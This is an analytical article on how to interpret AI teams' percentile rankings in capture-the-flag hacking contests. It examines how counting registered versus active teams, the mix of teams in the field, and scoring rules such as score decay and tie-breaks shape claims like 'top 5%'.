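# How to read AI teams' percentile rankings in open capture-the-flag contests

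## Capture-the-flag contests and what "top five percent" states

A capture-the-flag contest (CTF) is a hacking competition in which teams solve security puzzles to recover hidden strings of text called flags. The security conference DEF CON has hosted one since 1996. Hundreds now take place every year, many of them online and open to anyone, and they are used for corporate recruiting and university teaching. Since 2025, AI developers and researchers have also entered AI systems in contests built for people, and they often report the result as a percentile ranking such as top 3%, top 5% or top 10%.

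### How a contest works

A flag is the proof that a team has solved a challenge, such as "Y0u F0und Th3 Fl4g", the example in the description of UC Santa Barbara's *iCTF*. Organisers usually put flags in a standard format so that players can recognise them and a server can check them without a judge. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey of contest practice for the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes the common categories of challenge. In "pwn" challenges, a team breaks into a program running on the organisers' server. In reverse engineering challenges, it takes apart a compiled program to find what is hidden in it. Teams attack a website in web challenges, break a flawed encryption scheme in cryptography challenges, and extract a flag from something like a damaged file or a recording of network traffic in forensics challenges. Contests for beginners add a miscellaneous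 category of looser puzzles.

Most contests, including those behind the percentile claims about AI, use the Jeopardy format. Every team gets the same fixed set of separate challenges, called the board, and can work through it in more or less any order without interference from other teams. CTFd's *Cyber Security Competitions*, an introduction from a company that hosts such events, gives the usual length as about 72 hours. In the attack and defence format, each team runs its own copy of the same vulnerable services. It has to find the holes, patch them without taking the services down, and exploit the same holes to steal flags from the other teams. These events are harder to run and can overwhelm newcomers, so organisers mostly keep them for invited teams.

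The team with the most points when the contest ends wins, and ties often go to the faster team. Organisers may fix the points for each challenge in advance or let them fall as more teams solve it.

Team sizes vary widely. The school contest picoCTF allows at most five people per team, while Janse van Rensburg and Baker found well-known events with no limit. The joint Brazilian team pwn de queijo had roughly 73 active participants in the DEF CON qualifier of May 2026, according to CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026). Members often divide the challenges by speciality and hardly interact, so a large team can work on many challenges at once. It still counts as one entry on the scoreboard, the same as a student playing alone.

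### From school contests to DEF CON

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) sorts contests into three levels. School contests such as picoCTF are the easiest. Each challenge involves a well-known weakness, and players can reach the flag in a few steps. University contests such as New York University's CSAW are moderately difficult. DEF CON is at the expert level. Its qualifier is an online Jeopardy contest with open registration, according to the contest calendar CTFtime, and its finals take place in Las Vegas.

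These labels are rough. picoCTF is meant for school and college students, but anyone aged 13 or over can enter, and players who are ineligible for prizes still appear on its global scoreboard. A single contest can also include challenges of different levels. Tang and colleagues ran a university contest with 17 new challenges and rated most of them at or slightly above CSAW level, with one or two nearer to picoCTF and two or three close to DEF CON.

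How well an AI system does depends heavily on the contest's difficulty. In March 2025, Anthropic's model Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges at picoCTF. In April it solved none at PlaidCTF, a hard contest, or at the DEF CON qualifier.

### Agents, harnesses and elicitation

A language model on its own only produces text. To play in a CTF, it needs software that passes it the challenge files, runs its commands, returns the output and stores notes for later. This software is called a harness, and a model in a harness is called an AI agent. The agent plans a step, runs a command, reads the result and repeats until it submits a correct flag or runs out of turns or budget.

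Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, describe a very simple case. They work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company that develops the agent framework CAI and sells subscriptions to the model behind it. In a contest on industrial control systems, one 400-point challenge gave players a program they were not allowed to run and a hint about "string theory". CAI took the hint literally, using a standard tool to list the readable text in the file and searching that text for the word "flag". It found the answer in 6 minutes 38 seconds, including some checks for other text encodings.

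An AI team's entry includes the model, the harness, the computing power and any help people give along the way, not just the agent.

One reason to enter a contest instead of relying on benchmarks is that the benchmarks in this area tend to be old contests. Tang and colleagues mention InterCode-CTF, with 100 problems from picoCTF, and NYU CTF Bench, with 200 from CSAW. Players publish their solutions once a contest is over, so a model may have seen the answers in its training data. A new contest has new challenges. Anthropic gives this as a reason for entering Claude, along with the chance to measure it against people of widely varying skill, from school teams to professional researchers. It also values the deadline. A few days are enough to try a different prompt but too short to improve the model, so the result shows what the model and its operators can do at the time of the contest.

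The other main reason is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do on a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists careful prompts and access to outside tools among the ways to do this, and warns that evaluators who do it badly may underestimate a model. In Anthropic's picoCTF entry, for example, Claude's score rose most slowly while a researcher was typing challenge details into the ordinary chat window by hand. It rose much faster once Claude could use Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. Someone who had tested Claude only in the chat window would have underestimated it.

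In March 2025 Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, opened AI tracks at two capture-the-flag contests to outside teams, with $7,500 in prizes across the two. Palisade used the contests to check earlier tests of the models. If outsiders competing for prizes get more out of the available models than evaluators did in their own laboratories, the earlier tests understated what the models can do.

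### The definition, and a field of 200

The percentile itself is simple arithmetic:

top x% = 100 × rank / teams counted

A team's percentile is its rank divided by the number of teams, times 100, so lower is better. At picoCTF, Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams, which is 2.8%, and Anthropic reports this as the top 3%. The lowest possible percentile is 100 divided by the number of teams, so first place among 20 teams is also "top 5%".

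Some authors instead give the share of teams that an entry outperformed, which is 100 minus x. This calculation is worth checking. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that CAI, at its best moment in each of five contests, outperformed at least 97.8% of the field. But their table lists CAI's best overall place in one of those contests as 6th of 163 teams, which gives 96.3%. The claim would match the table if they had used CAI's first place among the AI teams in that contest instead of its place in the whole field.

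Suppose an AI entry comes tenth in a field of 200 teams, which puts it in the top 5%. If the contest has 20 easy challenges, nine teams might solve all of them, the AI entry 19, and half the field at least 15. If the 20 challenges are very hard, nine teams might solve two each, the AI entry one, and the other 190 teams none. The percentile is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from it which contest took place.

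The same work can also rank lower against stronger teams. If the AI entry still solves 19 challenges on the easy board, but 80 of the 200 teams are professionals who solve every challenge, it drops to 81st, or top 40.5%.

A percentile gives only a team's rank within one group of teams on one set of challenges. It doesn't show the gaps between teams, so tenth place may be a minute behind ninth or half the challenges behind. It also doesn't show how many challenges the team solved or how hard they were. Scoring in the Jeopardy format is absolute, as OtterSec's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* points out, because a team either solves a challenge or does not. The format therefore produces at least a count of solved challenges, but converting the result to a percentile discards it.

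In Anthropic's results, for example, Claude solved 78% of the challenges at picoCTF and placed in the top 3%. A week later, at a contest called AI vs. Humans, it solved 19 of 20 challenges (95%) and placed 30th of 161 teams, in the top 19%.

### The headline claims

The claims that made such figures familiar all date from 2025.

| Event | Date | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 14–16 March 2025 | Palisade Research: AI teams in the top 5% |
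| Cyber Apocalypse | March 2025 | Palisade Research: AI teams in the top 10% |
| picoCTF | 7–17 March 2025 | Anthropic: Claude in the top 3% |
| AI vs. Humans | 14–16 March 2025 | Alias Robotics: CAI 6th after three hours, 21st at the end, first among AI teams |
| Cyber Apocalypse | March 2025 | Alias Robotics: CAI 22nd after three hours, 859th at the end |
| UWSP Pointer Overflow | 14 September–16 November 2025 | Alias Robotics: CAI 14th at its peak, 21st at the end |
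| Dragos OT CTF | 29–31 October 2025 | Alias Robotics: CAI first in hours 7–8, 6th at the end |
| Neurogrid | late 2025 | Alias Robotics: CAI first among 155 AI teams |

Each of these organisations has a stake in the results in its own rows. Palisade ran the AI tracks whose results it reports, Anthropic develops Claude, and Alias Robotics has a product to sell. The full title of Alias Robotics' paper on the Dragos contest, *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), includes the phrase "AI Top-10 Ranker". Unlike the other results, CAI's first place at Neurogrid is a ranking among the AI teams. Human-only and AI-agent teams registered separately there, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*.

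Palisade argues for reporting results this way because a comparison with people is easier to interpret than a benchmark score. Someone who learns that a model solves 60% of a benchmark needs to know what the tasks are to interpret the number, and few people outside the field do. They can understand "better than 95% of the teams" without that knowledge. This argument seems right, though limited, and it probably explains why the figure has been so widely repeated. The press release for the International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey for policymakers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, included it among the main findings. According to the version carried by the Australian news agency AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, an AI agent had placed in the top 5% of teams "in a major cybersecurity competition".

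The excerpt on cyberattacks does not name the competition, but its figure matches Palisade's for AI vs. Humans. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) describes that contest as a 48-hour event with 20 challenges, mainly in cryptography and reverse engineering. The excerpt gives a policy reader little reason to picture a broad test of hacking against seasoned professionals. Press coverage went further than the excerpt. The headline of The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* presents an unqualified win for the agents, although the article adds that the very best human teams kept pace.

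Readers therefore need to know what went into the comparison to interpret it. The percentile depends on which teams are counted, and the published totals for AI vs. Humans range from 161 to about 400. The scoring rule and tie-break determine how solves become a rank. Rank can also change with the length of the contest and when the scoreboard is read; CAI was 22nd in Cyber Apocalypse after three hours and 859th at the end. The difficulty of the challenges determines how far an agent gets before it stalls. The AI entry's result also reflects its harness, the number of attempts, human help, and the choice of which result to publish. Human teams now use AI too. In a 2026 contest that Hack The Box ran for company teams, agents appeared in 17 of the top 25, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

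## Who is in the field: registered, active, casual and expert teams

### The count at AI vs. Humans

Palisade's claim that an AI team finished in the top 5% of AI vs. Humans depends on counting every team that signed up. Palisade's own paper on the event, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025), reports 403 registered teams. Only 158 of them (152 human and six AI) were active, meaning they solved at least one challenge. The best AI team, CAI, came 20th, which puts it in the top 5.0% of registered teams and the top 12.7% of active ones. The body of the paper gives both percentages, but the abstract gives only the top 5%.

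The other 245 teams never scored. Some may have tried and failed, and others probably never opened a challenge, since a team can sign up for an open online contest without committing to play.

Other organisations count the same event differently. Anthropic gives the field as 161 teams and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues as 163, with CAI in 21st place instead of 20th. Hack The Box, which hosted the contest, lists eight AI teams, while Petrov and Volkov list six teams running seven agents. It also describes all 403 registered teams as human. Nobody explains these discrepancies, though some may come from counting Palisade's two agents as one team or two. CAI's percentile stays between 12% and 13% on any of the three smaller totals, but changes a lot if the total is 403.

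By Anthropic's count, Claude finished in the top 19% at the same event. Petrov and Volkov list a team called FCT, entered by a frontier AI lab, with the same rank and number of solves that Anthropic reports for Claude, so this is very likely the same entry. Palisade's headline method would have put it in the top 7.4%. CAI and Claude solved the same number of challenges and finished ten places apart, but a reader who sees "top 5%" for CAI and "top 19%" for Claude might conclude that CAI did far better.

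Press reports sometimes mix the two counts. The Decoder describes the contest as six AI teams against roughly 150 human teams, then puts the best AI team in the top five percent. A reader combining these figures would place that team seventh or eighth.

### Converting between registered and active teams

A team with no points can't finish ahead of a team that has scored. An active team's rank is therefore the same whether or not the inactive teams are in the count, and only the denominator changes:

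rank / registered = (rank / active) × (active / registered)

So to convert a percentile among active teams into one among registered teams, multiply it by the share of registered teams that were active:

top x% of registered = top x% of active × active / registered

The share of registered teams that solved at least one challenge was 39% at AI vs. Humans, 49% at Cyber Apocalypse (3,994 of 8,129) and 62% at picoCTF 2025 (6,533 of 10,460). The table applies the conversion to the AI entries reported by Anthropic and by Petrov and Volkov.

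| Contest | AI entry | Challenges solved | Rank | Top x% of registered | Top x% of active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | CAI | 19 of 20 | 20 | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| AI vs. Humans | Palisade React&Plan | 14 of 20 | 66 | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | CAI | 20 of 62 | 859 | 10.6% | 21.5% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | Palisade Claude Code | 5 of 62 | 2,496 | 30.7% | 62.5% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | Palisade Aider | 3 of 62 | 2,953 | 36.3% | 73.9% |
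| Cyber Apocalypse | Palisade React&Plan | 2 of 62 | 3,199 | 39.4% | 80.1% |
| picoCTF | Claude | 32 of 41 | 297 | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The conversion also limits the lowest percentile ranking an active team can get. The last active team is in the top 100% of active teams, so its percentile among registered teams equals the share of registered teams that were active. An entry that solved a single challenge could not finish lower than the top 49% of registered teams at Cyber Apocalypse, or the top 39% at AI vs. Humans.

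Palisade's React&Plan agent shows how generous it is to rank against all registered teams. It solved 2 of 62 challenges at Cyber Apocalypse and ranked below four in five active teams, but it still placed in the top 40% of registered teams. About two thirds of the challenges required interacting with external machines, which Palisade had not designed its harness to do.

CAI finished 859th of 8,129 registered teams at Cyber Apocalypse, ahead of 89% of them and 78% of the active teams. Petrov and Volkov call this the top 10%, though it is 10.6%, and conclude that the best AI outperformed 90% of humans. The ranking compares teams rather than individual people, and the contest had 18,369 registered players.

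Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues use both active and registered team counts in one comparison. Their field size for AI vs. Humans, 163, is close to the number of active teams, while their figure for Cyber Apocalypse, 8,129, is the number registered. These totals place CAI in the top 12.9% in AI vs. Humans and the top 10.6% in Cyber Apocalypse, consistent with their statement that its final rankings were all in the top 15%. Counting active teams in both contests would put CAI at 21.5% in Cyber Apocalypse, which is outside the top 15%.

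Percentiles among registered teams aren't directly comparable between contests, because the share of teams that are active varies. Including inactive teams improves CAI's percentile rank at AI vs. Humans by a factor of 2.6, but Claude's at picoCTF by a factor of only 1.6.

### Teams that tried and solved nothing

The active count leaves out teams that tried the challenges but solved none, even though an AI team that solved at least one did beat them.

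Most organisers don't publish how many registered teams took part. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) gives figures for a student contest in which teams worked with AI at different levels of autonomy. Seventy-five teams registered for its 2025 standard track. Thirty-eight took part, meaning they at least submitted a record of an attempt, even a failed one, or posted a message on the contest's chat server. Twenty-two solved at least one challenge. Tenth place would be in the top 13% of registered teams, the top 26% of those that took part and the top 45% of those with a solve.

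The middle figure is the fairest, though the test for counting a team as a participant was lenient. Where organisers publish only registered and active teams, the fairest percentile lies between the two, and it is probably closer to the active-team figure when the challenges are easy. CTFtime (2025) lists the challenges at AI vs. Humans as "Very Easy to Medium". Most teams that made a serious attempt would probably have solved at least one very easy challenge, so the 158 active teams are likely to be close to the number that played. The same goes for picoCTF, which has challenges for beginners.

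At PlaidCTF, a hard contest held in April 2025, Claude solved nothing, and according to Anthropic neither did about 70% of the teams that entered. Counting only active teams would exclude Claude and all of those teams, though many of them may have worked for hours. If organisers instead counted every team and gave tied teams the best place they shared, an entry with no solves would rank just outside the top 30%.

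### Who enters an open contest

A team counts as active once it has solved a single challenge, so the active teams can include both a student who solved only the warm-up challenge and a company team that played for days.

Janse van Rensburg and Baker analysed 879 events listed on CTFtime between 2015 and 2020 and found that the overwhelming majority were open to anyone. A small number admitted only school or university teams, and a handful required teams to qualify. CTFtime also gives each event a difficulty weight from 0 to 100, set by its administrators or by a vote of the competing teams. Most events had weights around 25, while DEF CON, PlaidCTF and the Taiwanese contest HITCON had weights above 90. The typical open contest is therefore fairly easy, and its organisers want people of varying skill to enjoy it.

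Fields have also grown. According to *To Play or Not to Play* (2026), an account of 20 years of contests with the team ENOFLAG, a normal field had 20 to 25 teams in 2006 and has several hundred now. CIPHER II, a 2006 contest, had 19. If many of the newcomers are beginners, an experienced team's percentile improves over the years even if its play stays the same.

The best evidence on who enters comes from picoCTF. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) analyse six years of records from the contest, which their institute at Carnegie Mellon University runs. Most participants each year were new to picoCTF. Among first-timers who played actively in 2021, 2023 and 2024, only 20–26% solved any hard challenges, and under 8% solved three or more. Across the whole field, the average solve rate for hard challenges was 5–7% in the years up to 2025.

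In 2026, picoCTF had 14,286 participants, of whom 4,338 were middle or high school students. The rest were university students and independent learners. Kearns and colleagues count 2,978 teams for that year, far fewer than the 10,460 that Anthropic gives for 2025. They don't say whether the field shrank or whether the two totals count different things. A team ranked 297th would be in the top 3% of 10,460 teams but only the top 10% of 2,978.

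picoCTF also drew some strong teams. In 2025, those ranked 6th to 50th solved 81% of the hard challenges, and Kearns and colleagues describe them as highly engaged competitors. These teams made up less than half a percent of those registered, and Claude finished about 250 places behind the last of them. Claude therefore placed in the top 3% mostly because it ranked above teams of learners.

Cyber Apocalypse attracts different players. The 2021 edition was the first Hack The Box contest open to everyone, and it drew 10,000 competitors, according to Dark Reading. According to the FAQ on Hack The Box's *HTB Capture The Flag*, beginners can play, and people can enter alone if an event's rules allow it. Teams in the 2025 edition averaged 2.3 players, so at least 37% of them must have had only one or two members.

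Professionals also enter these contests. Bits and Bytes Security's *Cyber Apocalypse 2025* (2025) is a player's account of competing with people from several companies on a team built around that of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software. In *Hack The Box Cyber Apocalypse 2024*, tkh4ck reports that the team from the Hungarian company Ukatemi solved 61 of 67 challenges in the 2024 contest and came 24th of 5,693 teams. A Hungarian university team came 47th that year.

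New student teams can also do well. *Cyber Apocalypse 2025 CTF* (2025), written by a team member, describes a four-person student team from IIIT Kottayam in India that formed in January 2025 and came 487th in March with 27,100 points. CAI came 859th with 19,275 points, but played for only about three hours. These accounts aren't representative, since people with good results are more likely to write about them, but they show that company teams, new student teams and people playing alone appear on the same scoreboard.

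There is less evidence on how long people play, because scoreboards record when a team submits a flag but not how long its members worked on it. Janse van Rensburg and Baker note that online contests tend to last longer than in-person ones, which suits hobbyists who fit them around other commitments. Committed teams put in much more time. Ukatemi's players sometimes continued until four in the morning, and the top teams at picoCTF in 2021 kept returning to unsolved challenges over several days. An entry that ranks above a casual team may have beaten people who played for one evening.

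### How the mix of teams changes the percentile

The percentile depends on how many teams of each kind entered and how many of them finished ahead of the AI entry. In a large field with experienced and casual teams:

top x% ≈ 100 × (E × e + C × c)

Here E and C are the shares of experienced and casual teams in the field, and e and c are the fractions of each group that finish ahead of the AI entry.

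Suppose that 60% of experienced teams and 2% of casual teams finish ahead of an agent in each of three contests. The agent would be in the top 3.2% in a school contest where 2% of the teams are experienced, the top 7.8% in a mass online event where 10% are experienced, and the top 60% in a selected field with only experienced teams. Its ranking differs only because the mix of teams does.

Teams that sign up and never play also affect the percentile, because none of them finishes ahead of an active team. If half of the registered teams in the mass event don't play, counting them changes the agent's 7.8% to 3.9%.

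At AI vs. Humans, the number of strong teams largely determined the best AI entry's rank. According to Hack The Box, 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges. Every AI entry missed at least one, so the best any of them could place was 20th, which CAI did on a tie-break. If 21 more such human teams had entered, CAI would have ranked 41st of 179 active teams, in the top 23%, with the same solves.

Averages over human teams also depend on which teams are included. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compare a solve rate of 95% for the AI teams with 71% for "top human teams" at this contest. But the 19 best human teams solved every challenge, so the 71% must be an average over a wider group. Calling that group "top" makes the AI teams look stronger than the best human teams, when they were slightly weaker.

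The same caution applies to rankings among AI teams. CAI placed first among six to eight AI teams, depending on who is counting. Petrov and Volkov invited nine startups that work on offensive AI, but none accepted. CAI's developers got in touch on their own initiative. With so many invited companies absent, CAI's first place doesn't show that it was the best AI system available.

In June 2025 Claude faced a more selective field in an invitation-only Jeopardy contest that Airbnb ran for teams from leading technology companies. It solved 15 of 30 challenges and came 39th of about 180 teams, in the top 22%. Its percentile was almost the same at AI vs. Humans, using Anthropic's count of 161 teams, but there it solved 19 of 20 challenges. Both the challenges and the field were different, so it isn't possible to tell how much each affected the result.

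### The collegiate defence contests

Claude has also competed against student teams that had to qualify, in the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a series of contests for university teams in the United States. Unlike in a Jeopardy contest, each team, called a blue team, maintains a company-style network while a red team of volunteer security professionals attacks it. Blue teams earn points by keeping services running and completing business tasks, and they lose points when the attackers break in.

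| Contest | Place of the AI team | Top x% | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 10th of 28 | 36% | Attackers targeted Claude less aggressively |
| Western regional final, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | 67% | Claude had no physical devices to defend |
| Western regional final, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | 56% | 30–40 agents; no physical devices to defend |
| National final, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | 64% | Up to 32 agents against teams of eight students |

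These percentiles look poor beside the top 3% at picoCTF partly because the fields are small and selected. In a field of nine, even the winner is only in the top 11%, and each lower place adds another 11 percentage points. The qualifier has also eliminated the weaker teams. Claude's 6th place in the 2025 regional final would correspond to 6th of 28, or the top 21%, if the eight student teams there were the best of the qualifier and all the eliminated teams would have finished behind Claude. That is the most favourable assumption, and in the actual qualifier seven weeks earlier, Claude came 10th.

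The national final has a more select field. All ten student teams in April 2026 had won a regional contest, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The University of Texas at San Antonio, for example, qualified by winning the Southwest regional, according to UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026). The AI team placed 7th of 11, ahead of four regional champions. That is arguably more impressive than many top-10% finishes in an open contest, although the percentile is 64%.

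Still, Claude and the students did not compete under the same conditions. Claude faced lighter attacks in the 2025 qualifier, and in that year's regional final it did not have to defend devices such as vulnerable security cameras because Anthropic could not reproduce the physical setup. In 2026 the AI team was again exempt from defending some devices, including a camera, a thermal printer and an industrial control panel, according to *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* by Qweary (2026), a member of the red team. The student teams also had AI available, as each received $100 in credit for using Claude.

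Some conditions worked against Claude. In the 2025 qualifier, Anthropic's researchers accidentally gave it an outdated version of its tool for running commands. In the regional final, it could never log on to one server because the server showed every visitor an animated aquarium made of text characters. The animation filled Claude's working memory, and the summary passed on to the next copy of Claude left out what it had been trying to do. Anthropic's Keane Lucas explained in Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) that a person can stop the animation with a keystroke.

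The ranks also combine quite different abilities. The AI team that placed fifth in the 2026 regional final kept fewer services running than most student teams and lost more points to attackers. But by Qweary's estimate, it answered more of the business tasks than all the other teams combined, though the judges found more than half of its answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete.

These contests test defence, so their results can't show how Claude would have ranked at picoCTF against a stronger field. A team might be good at breaking an encryption scheme but bad at keeping a mail server running under attack. The results do show that the same developer's models can place in the top 3% and the top 67% within a month, when both the field and the task change.

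### The open sign-up objection

A sceptic can object that beating an open field proves very little. Half or more of the registered teams may never score, and many of the others are beginners or people who play alone for an evening. An AI entry can reach a high percentile by solving challenges that any experienced player would solve, so its percentile mainly reflects how many inexperienced people signed up.

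Petrov and Volkov of Palisade compared the AI entries at AI vs. Humans with the best human teams in the field and found that the two groups solved challenges at about the same speed. They asked the human teams how they had kept up, and the players credited long experience and familiarity with the standard techniques. One said he was "playing on a couple of internationally-ranked teams with years of experience".

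Other accounts of the contest support this. Anthropic's researcher started Claude 32 minutes late because he was moving house. Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes, measured from its own start. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI solved one challenge first, four minutes ahead of the human team M53. All of these sources have an interest in the AI entries looking good, but the scoreboard recorded the times.

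The reply is good because it doesn't depend on the weak teams. Removing every absent or inexperienced team would change CAI's percentile but not how its solve times compare with those of the best teams. The reply also rules out the extreme form of the objection, that the AI entries only beat people who weren't playing, because CAI finished ahead of 133 human teams that had solved at least one challenge.

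But this evidence supports a narrower claim than "top 5%". It concerns speed on cryptography and reverse engineering challenges of at most medium difficulty, where the experienced players already knew the usual methods. The comparison also depends on which experienced teams entered. CTFtime gave the event a rating weight of 0.00, so a good result could not improve a team's ranking there, and the world's best teams had little reason to enter. Only ten teams had marked their interest on the event's listing. The AI entries kept pace with some experienced teams, but the published results don't show how many of those were among the world's strongest.

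The objection is stronger at Cyber Apocalypse, where 858 teams finished ahead of the best AI entry, including the team of four students from Kottayam. CAI's short playing time may explain much of the gap, but the final result doesn't show whether it would have caught up with more time.

How much the objection matters also depends on what the reader wants to know. Amateurs are a relevant comparison if the concern is that AI lowers the skill needed to cause harm. Anthropic has this worry, and mentions a user with limited coding ability who had used Claude to develop malware. An agent that outperforms most hobbyists who play seriously could give a less skilled person abilities that would otherwise take practice to acquire. An agent's percentile among active teams is some evidence of this, though people who enter hacking contests already know more about security than most people. The hundreds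 of casual teams below the agent on the scoreboard are irrelevant to whether AI can replace a specialist.

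## How points, score decay and tie-breaks turn solves into a rank

A team's percentile depends on its scoreboard rank as well as the number of teams counted. The organisers' rules determine how solved challenges become a rank, so two teams can swap places under a different rule without either solving more challenges.

### Fixed and falling values

With fixed scoring, the organisers set the value of each challenge before the contest and don't change it. In the simplest version, every challenge is worth the same, so the ranking follows the number of solves. AI vs. Humans appears to have worked this way, since Hack The Box reports that the best AI team earned 19 points for its 19 solves. Other organisers give harder challenges more points, so they have to judge the difficulty in advance. A 300-point challenge may have a shortcut that its author overlooked, and every team that finds it still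 gets 300 points for a few minutes' work.

Under dynamic scoring, also called score decay, each challenge starts at a high value that falls as more teams solve it. CTFd added this rule to its contest platform to correct organisers' misjudgements, and it lets organisers mix fixed and falling values on one board.

The platform's documentation, CTFd's *Dynamic Value*, gives the formula. The organisers choose an initial value, a minimum value and a "decay" number, which is how many solves it takes for the challenge to reach its minimum. After n solves:

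value = initial − (initial − minimum) × (n / decay)²

CTFd rounds the result up to a whole number and never lets it fall below the minimum. Because n is squared, the value falls slowly at first and faster later. For example, a challenge might have an initial value of 500, a minimum of 100 and a decay of 50. If n counts only the solves before the latest one, the challenge is worth 488 points after ten solves, 366 after 30, 257 after 40 and 116 after 50. The 51st solve brings it to the minimum. The documentation doesn't specify whether n should include the latest solve, but including it would lower these values by at most 16 points.

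### Who loses points when a value falls

In CTFd, when a challenge's value falls, teams that have already solved it lose points too, because every solver is credited with the current value. A team's total can therefore drop while the team is inactive. The platform rCTF, which OtterSec publishes, works the same way. The organisers of BSidesSF, a contest attached to a San Francisco security conference, warned players about this in its CTFtime listing, *BSidesSF CTF 2026* (2026).

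By the end of such a contest, the first and the last team to solve a challenge have the same number of points for it. Solving it early helps only if the two teams are tied on total points.

Organisers could instead let each team keep what the challenge was worth when the team solved it. With the same settings, the first of 50 teams would keep 500 points and the last would get 116. An AI entry that came first on ten such challenges would have 5,000 points, against 1,160 for a team that came last on all ten. Under this rule, an agent would directly earn more points by solving easy challenges faster.

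It isn't always clear whether a challenge's value falls for every team or only for those that solve it later. SHEcurity CTF's *Scoring Formula* (2026) presents its falling values partly as a reward for early solves, but values that fall equally for everyone give no such reward. A reader has to find out which rule applied before attributing an AI entry's points to its speed.

### Ten common solves against three rare ones

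Suppose team A solves ten challenges, each solved by 50 teams, and team B solves three, each solved by only ten teams. With the settings above, team A gets 10 × 116 = 1,160 points and team B gets 3 × 488 = 1,464, so team B ranks higher with seven fewer solves. If the organisers had instead fixed the values at 100 points for each commonly solved challenge and 300 for each rarely solved one, team A would rank higher, with 1,000 points to team B's 900.

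The shape of the curve can reverse it too. SHEcurity CTF uses a straight line, starting at 500 points and taking off 10 for each additional solve until the value reaches 100. GZCTF, another contest platform, uses an exponential curve:

value = S × [r + (1 − r) × e^((1 − x) / d)], rounded down

Here S is the initial value, r is the smallest fraction of S that the challenge can be worth, x is the number of solves, and d controls how fast the value falls. The table compares the three curves, with S = 500, r = 0.2 and d = 10 for the exponential one.

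| Teams that solve the challenge | Parabola | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 | 488 | 410 | 262 |
| 30 | 366 | 210 | 122 |
| 50 | 116 | 100 | 102 |
| Team A's total | 1,160 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Team B's total | 1,464 | 1,230 | 786 |

All three curves start at 500 and have a minimum of 100, but team A wins under the exponential one. You can't work out the scores from the platform alone, because organisers can change the settings. CTFd, for example, also offers linear decay, according to the configuration guide from Pulumi, which makes server setup tools.

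The ties a curve leaves can affect a team's percentile more than the choice of curve does. A field of 200 might have 50 teams like A, ten like B, and 140 that score less than either. Under the parabola, the ten B teams take the first ten places and the A teams take places 11 to 60. Under the exponential curve, the A teams take places 1 to 50, so each gains ten places, or five percentage points. But all 50 have the same number of points, so the tie-break spreads them over a quarter of the field.

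### When 40 agents join

Now suppose 40 more entrants join, all running agents, and each solves the three rare challenges. Each of those challenges now has 50 solves, so its value under the parabola falls from 488 to 116, and team B's total falls from 1,464 to 348. If the agents solve nothing else, team A keeps its 1,160 points and moves ahead of team B, although neither team has solved anything new.

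Agents that can solve the rare challenges would probably also solve the common ones. The common ones then fall to the minimum value, so team A loses only 16 points per challenge, while team B has lost 372 on each of its own. The agents finish with 1,348 points, team A with 1,000 and team B with 348.

When the 40 agents expand the field from 200 to 240, the ten B teams drop from places 1–10 to places 91–100, or from the top 5% to about the top 40%. Each loses 40 places to the agents and another 50 to the A teams, which overtake them because the rare challenges are now worth fewer points. With fixed values of 100 and 300 points, the agents would still have taken the first 40 places, but the A and B teams would have kept their order.

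Likewise, an AI entry that is the only agent to solve a hard challenge earns close to the full value, but if 40 other agents solve it too, they all earn little. A percentile from a contest with six AI teams is therefore hard to compare with one from a contest where most teams run agents, even if the challenges are equally difficult. Organisers who use CTFd can protect human teams' scores by hiding the AI entries, because solves by hidden teams don't change challenge values, but the AI entries then have no public rank.

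### Steeper curves

Some organisers have changed their scoring curves because of AI. OtterSec reports that KalmarCTF and LakeCTF adopted steeper curves, with a larger gap between the minimum and maximum values. The aim is to make a single challenge that people can solve and agents can't enough to win the contest, even if agents solve everything else at the first attempt.

OtterSec doesn't say what year either contest made the change, but KalmarCTF's challenges already had a wide range of point values in 2025. According to CTFtime, the final values ranged from 100 points for "RWX - Bronze" to 1,000 for several reverse engineering challenges.

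Suppose a board has 20 challenges, and each agent solves the same 19. All 19 fall to 100 points, so each agent scores 1,900. One human team solves the twentieth. If that challenge is worth 1,000 points, the team can leave nine of the others unsolved and still win. If it is worth 500, the team can leave only four unsolved. A larger gap in points between hard and easy challenges therefore helps people who spend their time on one very hard challenge instead of working through the easy ones.

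A steeper curve also lowers the value of moderately rare solves, as the table shows for challenges with ten solves. rCTF's *Scoring providers* lists an extreme version in which a challenge is worth its full value with one or two solves and nothing once a third team solves it. Another rule it lists sets the value by how late in the contest the first solve comes, regardless of the number of solves. Under that rule, one fast agent can lower a challenge's value for every team by solving it in the first few minutes.

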